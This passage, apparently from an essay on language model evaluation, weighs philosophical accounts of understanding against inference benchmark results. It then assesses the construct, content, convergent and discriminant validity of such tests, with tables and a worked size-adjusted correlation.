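| Account or requirement | What understanding involves | What a perfect score would show |
|---|---|---|
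| Model-based | The right internal representations or procedures | Indirect evidence of them |
| Ability-based | Success over a suitable range of tasks | Part of the ability, if it extends to new sentences |
| History | A suitable causal connection to the subject matter | Nothing about the connection |
| Experience | The relevant feelings or conscious experience | Nothing about the experience |

Some philosophers think that a model can refer to strawberries because people who had seen strawberries wrote its training text. Others think the model must have perceived things itself, or must intend to communicate. Two models could give identical answers and still differ on these conditions, so no set of answers could show whether a model meets any of them.

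Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state which of the accounts they are using and exactly which system is meant to understand what, but do not choose between the accounts themselves. The 2023 study falls short on the second point. It tested six models, most of them chat models, but one of its conclusions was that language models in general do not learn entailment "naturally". That conclusion needs evidence from more models, including ones without chat training.

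Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that today's systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal because their knowledge is only weakly unified. The contrast between "We are happy that" and "I hope" would be a fair test of the reliability he requires, because a model that gave the same answer to both would not be tracking the regularity.

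### How valid are the inference tests?

Philosophical disputes aside, tests differ in how well they measure the ability their makers have in mind, which is called construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found a weakness in almost every paper. The table compares the overall figures with the test set of Basmov and colleagues.

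| Practice | Benchmarks that follow it (%) | Basmov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2 | Clearly for each inference, loosely for understanding |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4 | Yes |
| Compares results with a similar benchmark | 35.2 | Yes, with SNLI and part of HANS |
| Compares models with people | 32.4 | Yes, with five chosen annotators |
| Uses statistical tests or error estimates | 16.0 | Agreement statistic for people, single runs for models |

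The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers judged the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the definitions the reviewers found, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning is disputed, and the meaning of "understanding" is disputed too.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all the important aspects of what it measures. The 2023 set covers four kinds of simple inference reasonably well, although it draws on only 400 basic pairs. It covers very little of language understanding as a whole. It has no conversations or longer passages and, unlike FraCaS, no items that combine several premises. This narrowness weakens the argument that passing shows understanding more than the argument that failing shows a lack of it, because failing a small but essential part of a skill can be revealing even when the rest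 is untested.

Convergent validity requires a test's scores to agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. This is hard to judge when all the pairs in a group have the same correct label. A model that tends to answer "true" will score higher on both plain pronoun pairs and pairs with presupposition triggers, even if it understands neither. A better score to compare would be how much more often the model answers "true" after "We are happy that" than after "I hope".

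Six models are also too few to show whether scores on two tests are correlated. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost perfect or absent. Researchers would need to give dozens of models both the pronoun items and another test of the same inference, such as plain questions ("Was anyone singing?"). Nobody appears to have done this. The two tests might not agree, since Porada found that tests of pronoun reference often rank systems differently.

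Discriminant validity requires that scores do not merely reflect some other ability. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a high score may reflect size rather than understanding. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the general ability standard statistical methods extract from many benchmark scores is often little more than a stand-in for model size. Kearns's own method includes size separately.

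A simpler correction shows how much this can matter. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between two tests, and let *r*₁ₛ and *r*₂ₛ be their correlations with model size. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₛ*r*₂ₛ) / √[(1 − *r*₁ₛ²)(1 − *r*₂ₛ²)]

If two tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 with model size, their correlation after controlling for size is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17. The original correlation of 0.7 is therefore little evidence that both tests measure the same ability.

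There are hints that tests of trivial inferences measure something besides general ability. The later version of GPT-4 was worse than the earlier one at distinguishing "We are happy that" from "I hope", and QwQ-32B did far better on law school reading questions than on the monotonicity set HELP, though doubtful labels may explain part of that gap. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test such rival explanations by measuring the other skills a task requires separately and looking at what the errors have in common. For the pronoun items, this would mean first checking whether a model can apply "true", "false" and "neutral" when the inference itself is not in doubt.
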